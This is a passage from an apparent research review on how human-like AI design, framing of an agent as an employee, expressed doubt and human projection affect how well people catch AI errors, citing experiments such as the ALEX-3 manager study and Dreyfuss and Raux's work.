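Very few experiments seem to vary how human an AI appears and then measure how well people catch its mistakes. Most measure only liking, trust or perceived risk. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people use a simulated language model with or without speech, and studied how far they trusted its information. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that human-like systems can seem more accurate, but people who think a system is more accurate may not miss more of its errors.

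KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (October 2026) describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users, which is even less directly related to oversight. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more perceived less security risk. Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas, who led the research, thinks a friendly voice makes people "forget about the security risk". He may be right, but the link could also arise because people who already consider their assistant safe enjoy it more. The survey measured how risky the assistants seemed to users and didn't test whether anyone overlooked a real threat.

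Researchers do measure error detection, but often while varying something other than how human the AI seems. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one study that measured error detection with and without a description of where the AI tends to fail, and another that recorded whether users copied or corrected text containing invented content.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is more relevant to what the firm needs to know. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered each question first, and was right on three of the six. Some participants saw neutrally worded answers, while others saw the same answers with emojis and emotional words, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic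 further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. This is the best evidence that making an interface less humanlike could help a reviewer, because both chatbots gave the same content and the researchers knew which answers were wrong. The result supports deleting the budget agent's compliments. It doesn't show that changing what the manager believes about the agent's mind would help, since Yazan and colleagues measured how warm the chatbot seemed, not whether people thought it had beliefs or feelings. The neutral chatbot also scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.7 for the warm one, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a very friendly one.

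Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots. Some checked every time and others never did, whatever the answer looked like. Changing a chatbot's tone probably won't make people who never check start checking. Those who consulted another AI tended to answer more accurately, while those who used ordinary web pages did not. Participants chose their own sources, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who chose each source.

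Human-like features can also interfere with a task without affecting trust. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which human-like robots in healthcare made people feel ashamed and reluctant to share critical information. A robot's face might also distract an operator from what its arm is doing. In a written budget, which has no face, praise and emojis still give the manager more to read before the figures.

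### Doubt in the first person

Deleting every human-sounding phrase would also remove one that can help. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions, and a fourth saw no AI answers. In one AI group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems".

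People who saw no expressions of doubt answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. First-person doubt raised that to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt raised it to 67.9%, which was not a reliable improvement. Treating each rejected AI answer as a flagged error gives a rough picture of how well each group told wrong answers from right ones:

| Group | AI's wrong answers rejected | AI's right answers rejected | d′ |
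|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 33% | 12% | 0.8 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 48% | 10% | 1.2 |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 40% | 11% | 1.0 |
| No AI answers (own answer differed from the AI's) | 65% | 22% | 1.1 |

People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person rejected more of its wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. This split between right and wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the overall rise in accuracy. People who saw this doubt still accepted about half of the wrong answers, and people with no AI did slightly better overall, with 74.2% correct.

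The researchers had added the doubt at random, so an answer that began "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The phrase seems to have helped anyway, by prompting people to check the answers elsewhere. They reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the doubtful answers, against 23% of the others, and someone who looks an answer up can keep it if it's right and drop it if it's wrong. The group also rejected more of the wrong answers that came without any doubt (44%, against 33% in the group that never saw any), so some of the caution spread to those answers too. The finance manager could benefit in the same way if there is a headcount file to check.

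First-person doubt didn't make the search engine seem more human. It scored 3.00 out of 5 for human-likeness with these phrases and 3.07 when it expressed no doubt, which isn't a reliable difference. People's reliance on it changed even though their impression of it didn't. The six-country experiment found a change in people's impression of the AI but not in their trust. Impression may still be linked to reliance or trust in other settings, but a firm can't judge how carefully people check its agent by how human the agent seems.

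Whether an answer expresses doubt may affect reliance more than whether it uses the word "I". Kim and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between the personal and impersonal phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and also 4% of the time when it began "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". For confident answers, the figures were 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 92% for "With high certainty it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase. Even so, reliance differed by at least 84 percentage points between doubtful and confident phrases, and by at most four between personal and impersonal phrases with similar confidence. A firm that changed "I'm sure" to "with high certainty" would remove the first person but leave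 the overconfidence.

People who saw the search engine express doubt in the first person were less inclined to use it again, scoring 2.91 out of 5 against 3.25 for those who saw no doubt expressed. A developer who judged the design by customer satisfaction could therefore remove the phrase that had made people more accurate. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends such phrases to designers, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

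The budget agent should attach "I'm not sure" only to the figures it guessed, so that the manager knows which lines to check first. Random doubt helped people who had eight questions and plenty of time, but on half the lines of every weekly budget it would probably lead to alarm fatigue. The agent would need to identify which figures it guessed, however, and Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' expressed confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

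## An experiment that labels the same work as a tool's or an employee's

Wiles and colleagues gave reviewers the same draft and changed only who the reviewers believed had written it. This seems to be the closest any study has come to the finance manager's situation, because the participants were working managers and many of them reviewed budgets. The researchers had planted errors in the draft, so they could count how many each manager caught. They didn't tell anyone not to anthropomorphise the author, but they described it to some managers as a tool and to others as an employee, and that label is a large part of what the advice asks firms to change.

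### Three accounts of who wrote the drafts

The 1,261 managers in the survey, many of them directors or executives, worked for private firms and regularly reviewed documents like those in the experiment. About a week later, 857 of them took part in the experiment, and 813 of those passed an attention check. The reviews took place from 9 to 16 January 2026, according to the trial's public registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*.

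Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, which were budgets for finance managers and job descriptions for those in human resources. Everyone saw the same drafts with the same errors. The introduction differed in these ways for finance managers:

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the budgets | The manager, using an AI tool | ALEX-3, "your AI employee" | Alex, "your employee" |
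| How long it or he had been there | The manager had recently started using it | Six months | Six months |
| Place in the firm | None given | Direct report, on the department's organisation chart | Direct report, on the department's organisation chart |
| Background | Generative AI that works from earlier reports and guidelines | Generative AI that works from earlier reports and guidelines | Recent hire from a similar job elsewhere |

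Two of these details limit what the experiment can show about the firm's advice. The introduction to ALEX-3 stated outright that it was a generative AI system, so managers in that group had already read much the same reminder that the finance manager gets. The tool version also made the manager the author of the drafts, while the other two versions made the manager a supervisor. If people check their own work differently from work they have delegated, the labels would produce a difference even if nobody thought of ALEX-3 as a person. Wiles and colleagues measured whom managers held accountable but not whether they attributed a mind to the AI.

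### No difference on average

Across all managers, those who thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts found errors about as well as those who thought they had used a tool. Average F1, the score that combines precision and recall, was 0.48 in the tool group and 0.004 lower in the ALEX-3 group. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, so the data are consistent with a loss of up to about 8% of the tool group's score, but not a much larger one. The ALEX-3 label had no statistically significant effect on any other main outcome, including requests for a further review and the share of responsibility managers took themselves.

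Some managers may have missed the label. When asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 89% of the ALEX-3 group answered correctly, compared with 76% of the tool group and 74% of the group with a human author. Missing the label would shrink any measured effect somewhat, but not nearly enough to reduce a large one to a difference of 0.004.

Managers in the tool group were also the most likely to say that knowing the source had affected how they reviewed, averaging 3.7 on a five-point scale against about 3.5 for the other two groups. Their reviews were no better, so relying on managers' own accounts of their checking would have suggested an effect of the label that doesn't appear in the error counts.

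### Firms that already list agents on their charts

The effect that made the paper well known appears among managers who had said in the earlier survey that their firm lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Adding each estimated effect to the tool group's average gives the following picture:

| | No agents on the chart: tool | ALEX-3 | Alex | Agents on the chart: tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
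|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 45% | 42% | 48% | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 62% | 62% | 56% | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 12% | 14% | 0% | 19% | 27% | 0% |

In firms with agents on the org chart, the ALEX-3 label lowered F1 by 0.069, or about 16%. It raised requests for another review by 22 percentage points and moved 8 to 9 points of responsibility from the manager to the AI.

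F1 fell because both recall and precision fell. Recall dropped from 0.37 to 0.30, so in a budget with 20 errors, ALEX-3's managers would catch about six instead of seven or eight. Precision dropped from 0.70 to about 0.62, so these managers seem to have become worse at telling errors from correct items. That is more worrying than if they had only become less suspicious, in which case they would have flagged fewer items and probably been right about a larger share of them. But managers who thought they had used a tool would still miss 12 or 13 of the 20 errors, which is a much bigger problem than the one or two extra misses that the label added.

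The extra requests for review look less like shirking given the task's incentives. Managers gained tickets for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets if they had caught more. Average recall was 0.37 in the tool group and lower in the ALEX-3 group, so requesting a review was usually the right choice. In the firms with agents on the chart, the ALEX-3 label led managers to match their requests to their need for help about 17 percentage points more often. These managers caught fewer errors, but they seem to have been better at judging when to ask for help.

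The experiment didn't include second reviewers, so it doesn't show whether the extra reviews make up for the weaker checking. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors. In the tool group, the first reviewer catches 7.4 of 20 errors on average, and half the drafts go to a second reviewer, which raises the average to about 9.7. In the ALEX-3 group, the first reviewer catches 6.0, but 72% of the drafts go to a second reviewer, which also raises the average to about 9.7. The firm would then get budgets of the same quality but pay for 22 more second reviews per hundred drafts. This estimate is optimistic, because a second reviewer will often miss the same hard errors as the first, and may also check less carefully on seeing the name ALEX-3.

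### Doubts about the subgroup

If 23% of the 813 managers worked at firms with agents on the chart, as in the full survey, that group had about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label. Fewer have an F1 score, because 100 of the 813 managers submitted no scorable review. The main finding therefore compares two groups of about 55 people.

With groups that small, the estimates are very uncertain. The paper's charts show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the 95% interval for the loss in F1 runs from almost zero to about 0.13. The difference between the two kinds of firm is clearest for requests for another review, where a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. For responsibility, the differences are significant only at the looser 10% level.

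The researchers could also have divided their managers in many other ways. The public part of the registration lists error detection and requests for review among the outcomes. It says that random assignment would balance managers by field, by how often they review work and by how much they use AI. It doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public. The blogger Ragnar Heil, describing a later version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues, notes that the split by organisation chart was not the main one they had registered. The researchers did have a theoretical reason for the split, since the idea of an "AI employee" should mean more to people whose firm already has one. They tried splitting managers by daily AI use, industry and firm size too, and none of those splits produced the same pattern. That makes the chart a more plausible cause, but a subgroup effect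 that barely reaches significance, when there is no average effect, still needs to be replicated.

The managers' scores with the human author give another reason for doubt. In firms with agents on the chart, the Alex label raised F1 by 0.052 and cut requests for another review by 14 points, while in other firms it slightly lowered F1 and slightly increased requests. Wiles and colleagues had no strong reason to expect a firm's AI agents to change how its managers review a human's work. The differences may be due to chance, which would mean that chance can move F1 in this subgroup by three-quarters as much as the headline effect. Or they may be real, which would mean that these managers respond strongly to labels of every kind and that an explanation specific to AI is not enough.

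The labels were assigned at random, so the comparison between ALEX-3 and the tool is fair within each kind of firm. But firms weren't randomly assigned to put agents on their charts. The firms that do so are larger and more often in technology, and their managers in the study were more junior and used AI more. Some of these managers may also tend to agree with whatever a survey states. They were more likely than other managers to report that their firm presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%) and as a teammate (51% against 24%), and twice as likely to report that it discourages using AI (18% against 9%). Their firms could be sending mixed messages, but managers who agree with every statement in a survey may also review work less carefully. The experiment therefore can't show that taking an agent off the chart would make managers review work better.

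### "18% fewer errors"

Most people who have heard of this experiment will have seen a simpler result. In BCG's summary of their *Harvard Business Review* article, Kropp and colleagues, who include three of the paper's four authors, report that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. They also report that managers' own accountability fell by 9 points and the AI's rose by 8. The summary attributes these results to a study of more than 1,200 managers and doesn't mention organisation charts.

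These must be subgroup figures, or very close to them. In the whole sample, managers' own share of responsibility fell by about 2 points and the AI's rose by about 3. Recall fell by about 1% in the whole sample and 19% in the subgroup, so the 18% also fits only the subgroup. The 1,200 is the number of people who answered the survey, about six times the size of the subgroup.

BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), a notice about a *Wall Street Journal* article, repeats the 18% figure with the same omission. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* instead cites the 16% figure and the 44% rise in requests for review, again as if they described managers in general. It also misreports the 23% of managers who reported agents on their firm's charts as 23% of firms.

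*Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) contains another error, the claim that managers assigned an AI employee became more worried that AI would replace them. In the March draft of the paper, the label had no detectable effect on job insecurity, which was less than one point lower in the ALEX-3 group. In the earlier survey, managers whose leaders call AI a teammate did report more concern about their jobs, but those managers differ in many other ways, so the survey can't show that the word "teammate" caused the concern.

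Other journalists reported the result correctly. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, and The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) both say that the label made little difference overall but a larger one in the subgroup. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* says the same, covering the version of the paper released in July 2026 and giving the same 16%. Heil, citing the later version, reports that 17% fewer errors were found. The estimates hardly changed between versions, and the larger disagreement is about which managers they describe.

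The finance manager's firm refers to its agent as software and presumably keeps it off the organisation chart. For firms like this one, the best estimate is that calling the agent an employee would raise F1 by 0.015, which is indistinguishable from no effect. An executive who has read the 18% figure might wrongly expect that the firm's policy prevents a large loss of accuracy.

### What the human author rules out

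Managers who thought that a person, Alex, had written the drafts and managers who thought they had used a tool had average F1 scores within 0.001 of each other. In firms with agents on the org chart, managers did better with Alex than with ALEX-3. Being like a person therefore can't be enough to weaken a check, because if it were, managers would have checked Alex's drafts least carefully.

The result goes against the simplest argument for the advice, that managers assume a colleague is competent and acts in good faith. But Alex was a recent hire from another company, and managers may not trust such a person much. A fair test of the argument would compare a trusted colleague with an unfamiliar contractor. Alex resembles the contractor, and the experiment included no trusted human colleague. ALEX-3 might also combine the worst of both descriptions, with an employee's standing and a machine's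 supposed accuracy. Jenna Young of Korn Ferry similarly suggests that people see a personified agent as all-knowing and infallible.

The requests for review count against the infallibility explanation. If managers had believed ALEX-3 couldn't make mistakes, they would have had no reason to want a second opinion, but they asked for one far more often. Whatever weakened their checking, they were still willing to believe that the draft contained errors.

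Wiles and colleagues support their claim that ALEX-3 differs from Alex with a separate statistical test, but it adds less than it seems to. The test assumes that the Alex label has the same effect in both kinds of firm. Under that assumption, comparing ALEX-3 with Alex gives exactly the same estimate of how firms with agents on the chart differ from the rest as comparing it with the tool does (−0.084 in both analyses). The better evidence is that a human author didn't lower anyone's scores much.

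### Whose mistake it would be

The researchers' explanation is that people tend to check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool feels that any mistake is their own, as with a spreadsheet. Wiles told HCAMag that if you start "calling your spreadsheet Steve", you may eventually believe that Steve made the mistake. Krass quotes a manager interviewed for the research who spoke this way about their firm's agent, Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

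Managers could also blame a human employee, so the explanation needs a further step. Wiles told the New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that managers of people tend to think "if someone on my team makes a mistake, that's on me". With an AI employee, they can blame the technical team or the executives who wanted it. The firm can't discipline or dismiss the agent, so when managers blame it, nobody is held responsible. Wiles and colleagues call this gap an accountability wedge. In the later version, according to Heil, they compare it to a game of hot potato and add that a second review creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone.

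The belief that a subordinate's mistakes are "on me" shows up only in firms with agents on the org chart. Managers there kept 57% of the responsibility for Alex's work, 51% for the tool's and 42% for ALEX-3's, and F1 fell in the same order. In other firms, managers kept less responsibility for Alex's work (56%) than for the tool's (62%) and reviewed the two about equally well.

Poor checking could also have caused the shift in blame, rather than the reverse, since managers divided up the responsibility after they had finished reviewing. Someone who knew they had skimmed the drafts might have blamed ALEX-3 to excuse it. To establish the order, the study would have needed to ask about responsibility before the review, or change it deliberately.

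One of the paper's own checks counts against the explanation, though the researchers don't discuss it in these terms. When they split managers by firm size, those at firms with up to 1,000 employees gave ALEX-3 5.5 points more of the responsibility than they gave a tool, and kept 5.8 points less for themselves. The shift towards the AI was statistically stronger than the one in firms with agents on the chart. Yet F1 rose by 0.005, and requests for another review stayed the same. If accuracy fell in proportion to the blame that managers shed, F1 should have dropped by about 0.04 in these firms, which is barely compatible with the data. This split is as exploratory as the other one and deserves the same suspicion.

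Other research on blame doesn't settle the matter. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports the opposite effect: people see an employee who is paired with AI as the one mainly responsible, even when that is unwarranted. It suggests that people assign more responsibility to whoever seems more autonomous. That might reconcile the two findings, since an AI with a job title and six months on the team presumably seems more autonomous than a tool that someone has just started using. Hou and colleagues' finding that wording didn't shift blame helps little here, because their readers had no work to sign off and so no blame of their own to shift.

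Managers may also be unsure who is responsible, whatever they call the agent. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should answer for an AI's failures. The studies collected in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) differ on whether blame falls on the chief technology officer, the vendor or the board. If a firm has never decided who is responsible, a name like ALEX-3 gives managers one more candidate to blame, and removing the name still leaves the others.

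### Naming an owner

Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms give each agent a human owner who answers for its work, and set minimum standards for reviewing that work. Kropp told Rogelberg that firms needn't stop naming their agents or listing them on charts, provided they manage the resulting change in behaviour. This approach differs from telling managers that the agent isn't a person, and it would make sense even if nobody thought the agent had a mind.

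The experiment didn't test whether adding managers' names to a register of agents would make them feel responsible. ALEX-3 already reported directly to the manager, who signed off the budget. If that didn't make managers in the subgroup feel responsible, being named in a register may not either, unless they face consequences when the budget is wrong.

A better trial would vary the label and the managers' responsibility separately. Some managers would review work labelled as a tool's, and others would review the same work labelled as ALEX-3's. Half of each group would learn beforehand that they must personally explain any error found later. If the accountability explanation is right, this warning should remove most of the difference between the two labels. If warned managers still caught fewer errors in ALEX-3's work, something about the idea of an AI employee would be weakening their checks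 directly, and the evidence for advising against anthropomorphism would be stronger than it is from this experiment.

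## Experiments on predicting where an AI will fail

Managers can't check every step of a budget, even if they feel responsible for it, so they have to guess where the mistakes are. Human colleagues make most of their mistakes on the hard steps, so a reviewer reads the forecast of pension costs closely and skims the column totals. A manager who reviews an AI agent's work the same way is assuming that it makes mistakes where a person would, even if they would never claim that it has a mind.

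Suppose a budget takes 100 steps, of which a person would find 40 hard and 60 easy, and the agent makes 20 errors. The manager has time to check 40 steps, chooses the hard ones, and finds every error in the steps they check. The result depends on where the agent's errors fall:

| Agent's errors | On hard steps | On easy steps | Caught by checking the hard steps | Caught by checking 40 steps at random (average) |
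|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on hard steps, like a person's | 16 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Unrelated to human difficulty | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Mostly on easy steps | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |

Compared with a random check, the human model doubles the number of errors the manager catches when the agent fails like a person, and halves it when the pattern is reversed. If the agent's errors are unrelated to what people find hard, the manager catches as many as a random check would but underestimates how many remain. For example, a manager who believes that four-fifths of errors fall on hard steps, and finds eight there, will conclude that about two remain when there are actually twelve.

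### Expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit *human projection*. They gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and the average person solved 67%, but a problem's difficulty for humans did not predict whether ChatGPT would fail it. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty, including problems that nearly every adult solved.

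Next, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Everyone tried the problems first and could earn a bonus for accurate estimates. The estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, but its actual success rate was close to 80% throughout. On the easiest problems, which a busy reviewer skips, people therefore expected ChatGPT to have only about half as many failures as it actually had.

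Estimates fell much less for ChatGPT than for an average person, for whom they fell from about 85% to 30%. The estimates for ChatGPT were closer to those that the most optimistic tenth of the other group gave for a human. Participants seem to have thought of ChatGPT as someone very good at mathematics rather than as an average person.

Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one more problem. A success raised people's expectations more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy, though difficulty mattered less after failures. Both inferences make sense when judging a person, since someone who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus. But they could lead a manager who has just read the budget agent's clever forecast to skip checking its column totals.

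Participants in the ChatGPT group had read an explanation of language models and knew they were judging an AI, but they still used how hard a problem is for humans as a guide. This suggests the firm's reminder may not work. However, the experiment didn't measure whether participants attributed a mind to ChatGPT. Someone can expect any machine to fail at a complicated problem without thinking of the machine as a person.

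### A named assistant and a black box

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether a less human presentation reduces projection. They describe the degree of projection with a number λ between 0 and 1:

difficulty people expect for the AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × the AI's real difficulty

Someone with a λ of 1 who sees the AI beat humans on hard problems concludes that it is more able than humans and must beat them on easy problems too. In the researchers' model, such a person never settles on using the AI for only one kind of problem, even when that would work best.

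In one experiment, humans solved 78% of an easy set of problems and 23% of a hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice decisions about whether a human or the AI should attempt a problem, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who should attempt ten more problems of each kind. Their best strategy was to give the AI only the hard problems, which would result in an average of 14.4 correct solutions out of 20. Giving the AI every problem would result in 13.2, and giving it none would result in 10.1.

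Some participants dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Others dealt with a "black box", which the researchers described without reference to humans. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

The finding that the black-box group made better choices needs replication, because it comes from a sample of 117 people and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer of the black-box group gave the AI everything, but no more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that those participants had misjudged which set was harder, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the later sample. The change was reasonable, but they made it after seeing a disappointing result.

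The proposed mechanism has some support. By the end of practice, people in the black-box group no longer expected the AI's success on one kind of problem to go with success on the other. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations, but adjusting for these barely changed the difference between the groups in how many people delegated everything to the AI. The experiment therefore offers some support for removing the budget agent's name and picture. However, it tested how people decided who should do the work and did not require them to find mistakes in answers.

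### When a mistake looks absurd

Projection can also make people too harsh. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that chooses from answers people have already vetted. When Dewey fails, it usually answers a different question well. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

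The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half of the parents saw useless answers that were understandable misunderstandings, and the other half saw strange ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Few people in either group went on to use it (about 6 who had seen strange mistakes and 15 who had not).

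Dreyfuss and Raux point out that most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so these parents were rejecting a good source. But they don't insist that projection is a bias, since people who know little about a system have to start from something. Projection is still risky for supervisors, because they can't tell much about how harmful a mistake is from how strange it looks. A catering bill under "payroll" might make the manager distrust a whole draft. An out-of-date headcount distorts far more lines but looks like a mistake anyone could have made.

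Expecting an AI to fail where a person would works better for some tasks than for others. Image-recognition systems perform worse with poor light, motion blur and partly hidden objects, much as people do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites research in which people could often predict when and how an AI would misclassify an image, and other research in which AI mistakes puzzled people.

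### What one answer suggests about another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people using a language model's answer to one question to predict how it would do on another. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

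People generalised selectively. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change anyone's prediction about the other. When people did generalise, their predictions could be badly wrong. After seeing the model Llama-2 correctly work out an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked the positions of players in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

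Inferences like these can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets every answer right. The same user sees the second model do advanced calculus, assumes it can do anything easier, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. It gets a third of them wrong because it can't do elementary calculus.

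Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. Their score was higher when people were confident about questions a model got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca had the best, 0.392. The researchers concluded that the largest models can give people false confidence.

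The difference between models is tiny, however. With that weighting, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. People would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of correctly answering questions it failed, and Alpaca roughly 61%. Misplaced confidence was therefore a problem with every model. These figures are only estimates of what people would believe, produced by a statistical model that the researchers trained on the survey.

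In a smaller comparison, participants judged answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or an AI had given them. When participants were confident that the same source would get another question right, human sources got it right more often than AI ones. Participants couldn't have applied different rules to humans and machines, so the most likely explanation is that a person's answer to one question is a better guide to their next answer than an AI's is. The human answers came from only 15 people, though.

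Experience with an AI doesn't necessarily correct the assumption behind these inferences. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Expecting an AI to choose as a person would

Managers also have to predict what an agent will prefer when there is no single right answer, such as how much risk to take with a contingency fund. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine economic decisions themselves and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user. The researchers showed them the chatbot's exact instructions and paid a bonus for accurate predictions. The chatbot was GPT-4o. Three of the decisions give an idea of the results:

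| Decision | People's own average | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens staked on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Choosing to cooperate in a game where each player gains by defecting | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. People's generosity also predicted their estimates for a similar decision they hadn't made themselves, so they weren't just repeating earlier answers.

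Another 300 people predicted what other humans would choose. On average, they projected their own preferences slightly more than the people predicting the AI had, but their predictions were far more accurate. For example, they expected others to give away 24 tokens, and the real average was 20. Projection causes smaller errors when people predict other humans because other humans are similar to them.

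Participants who used AI more often were no better at predicting its choices. People may learn little about an AI's preferences from using it if they never find out what it would have chosen in cases they decided themselves. The experiment made GPT-4o answer without written reasoning, and an agent that reasons first might choose differently.

He and colleagues show mathematically that, because of such misperceptions, an AI that comes closer to people's preferences can leave them worse off. Suppose a manager has no time to study a decision and can either follow a standing rule, which causes an average loss of 1, or delegate the decision to an agent. Delegating causes a loss equal to the square of the distance between the agent's choice and what the manager wants, but the manager perceives only half of that distance. If the agent is 2.1 units away, the manager perceives 1.05 and expects a loss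 of 1.10, so they follow the rule. If an improved agent is 1.9 units away, the manager perceives 0.95 and expects a loss of 0.90, so they delegate, and the actual loss is 3.61.

### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

If people expect an AI to fail like a person, errors on easy tasks should put them off more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

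Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. More errors led to lower bids, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The average bid was $0.23 when the errors fell on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they fell on hard ones, which was not a reliable difference (p = 0.161). Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones, so beliefs again changed without a detectable change in behaviour.

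The bids may not have been sensitive enough to detect the difference. The tool's success rate in the demonstrations was 90%, 70% or 50%. Someone who expected the same rate to continue, and cared only about the money, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. Their bids would have fallen by 20 cents between the highest and lowest rates, but actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain some of the low bids. If a large change in the number of errors moved bids so little, a change in the type of error could easily have gone unnoticed.

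An exploratory analysis found that people who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Other participants may already have known that AI can fail at simple things.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI that is unlike a human as long as they can see its pattern of errors clearly. For example, people rely on calculators, which are extremely unlike humans, because they know what calculators can do. The pattern was easy to see in this experiment because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty. Supervisors need to be able to use such a pattern to judge when to rely on a tool, but the average bid doesn't show whether people used it to bid more on the kind of diagram the tool drew well.

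Feedback may help people learn such patterns. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses many experiments on people working with AI. The few that gave people feedback tended to find that people and AI did better together than either alone, especially when the AI also explained its answers. The finance manager rarely gets such feedback, because nobody tells them which errors they missed.

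### Whether newer models fail more like people

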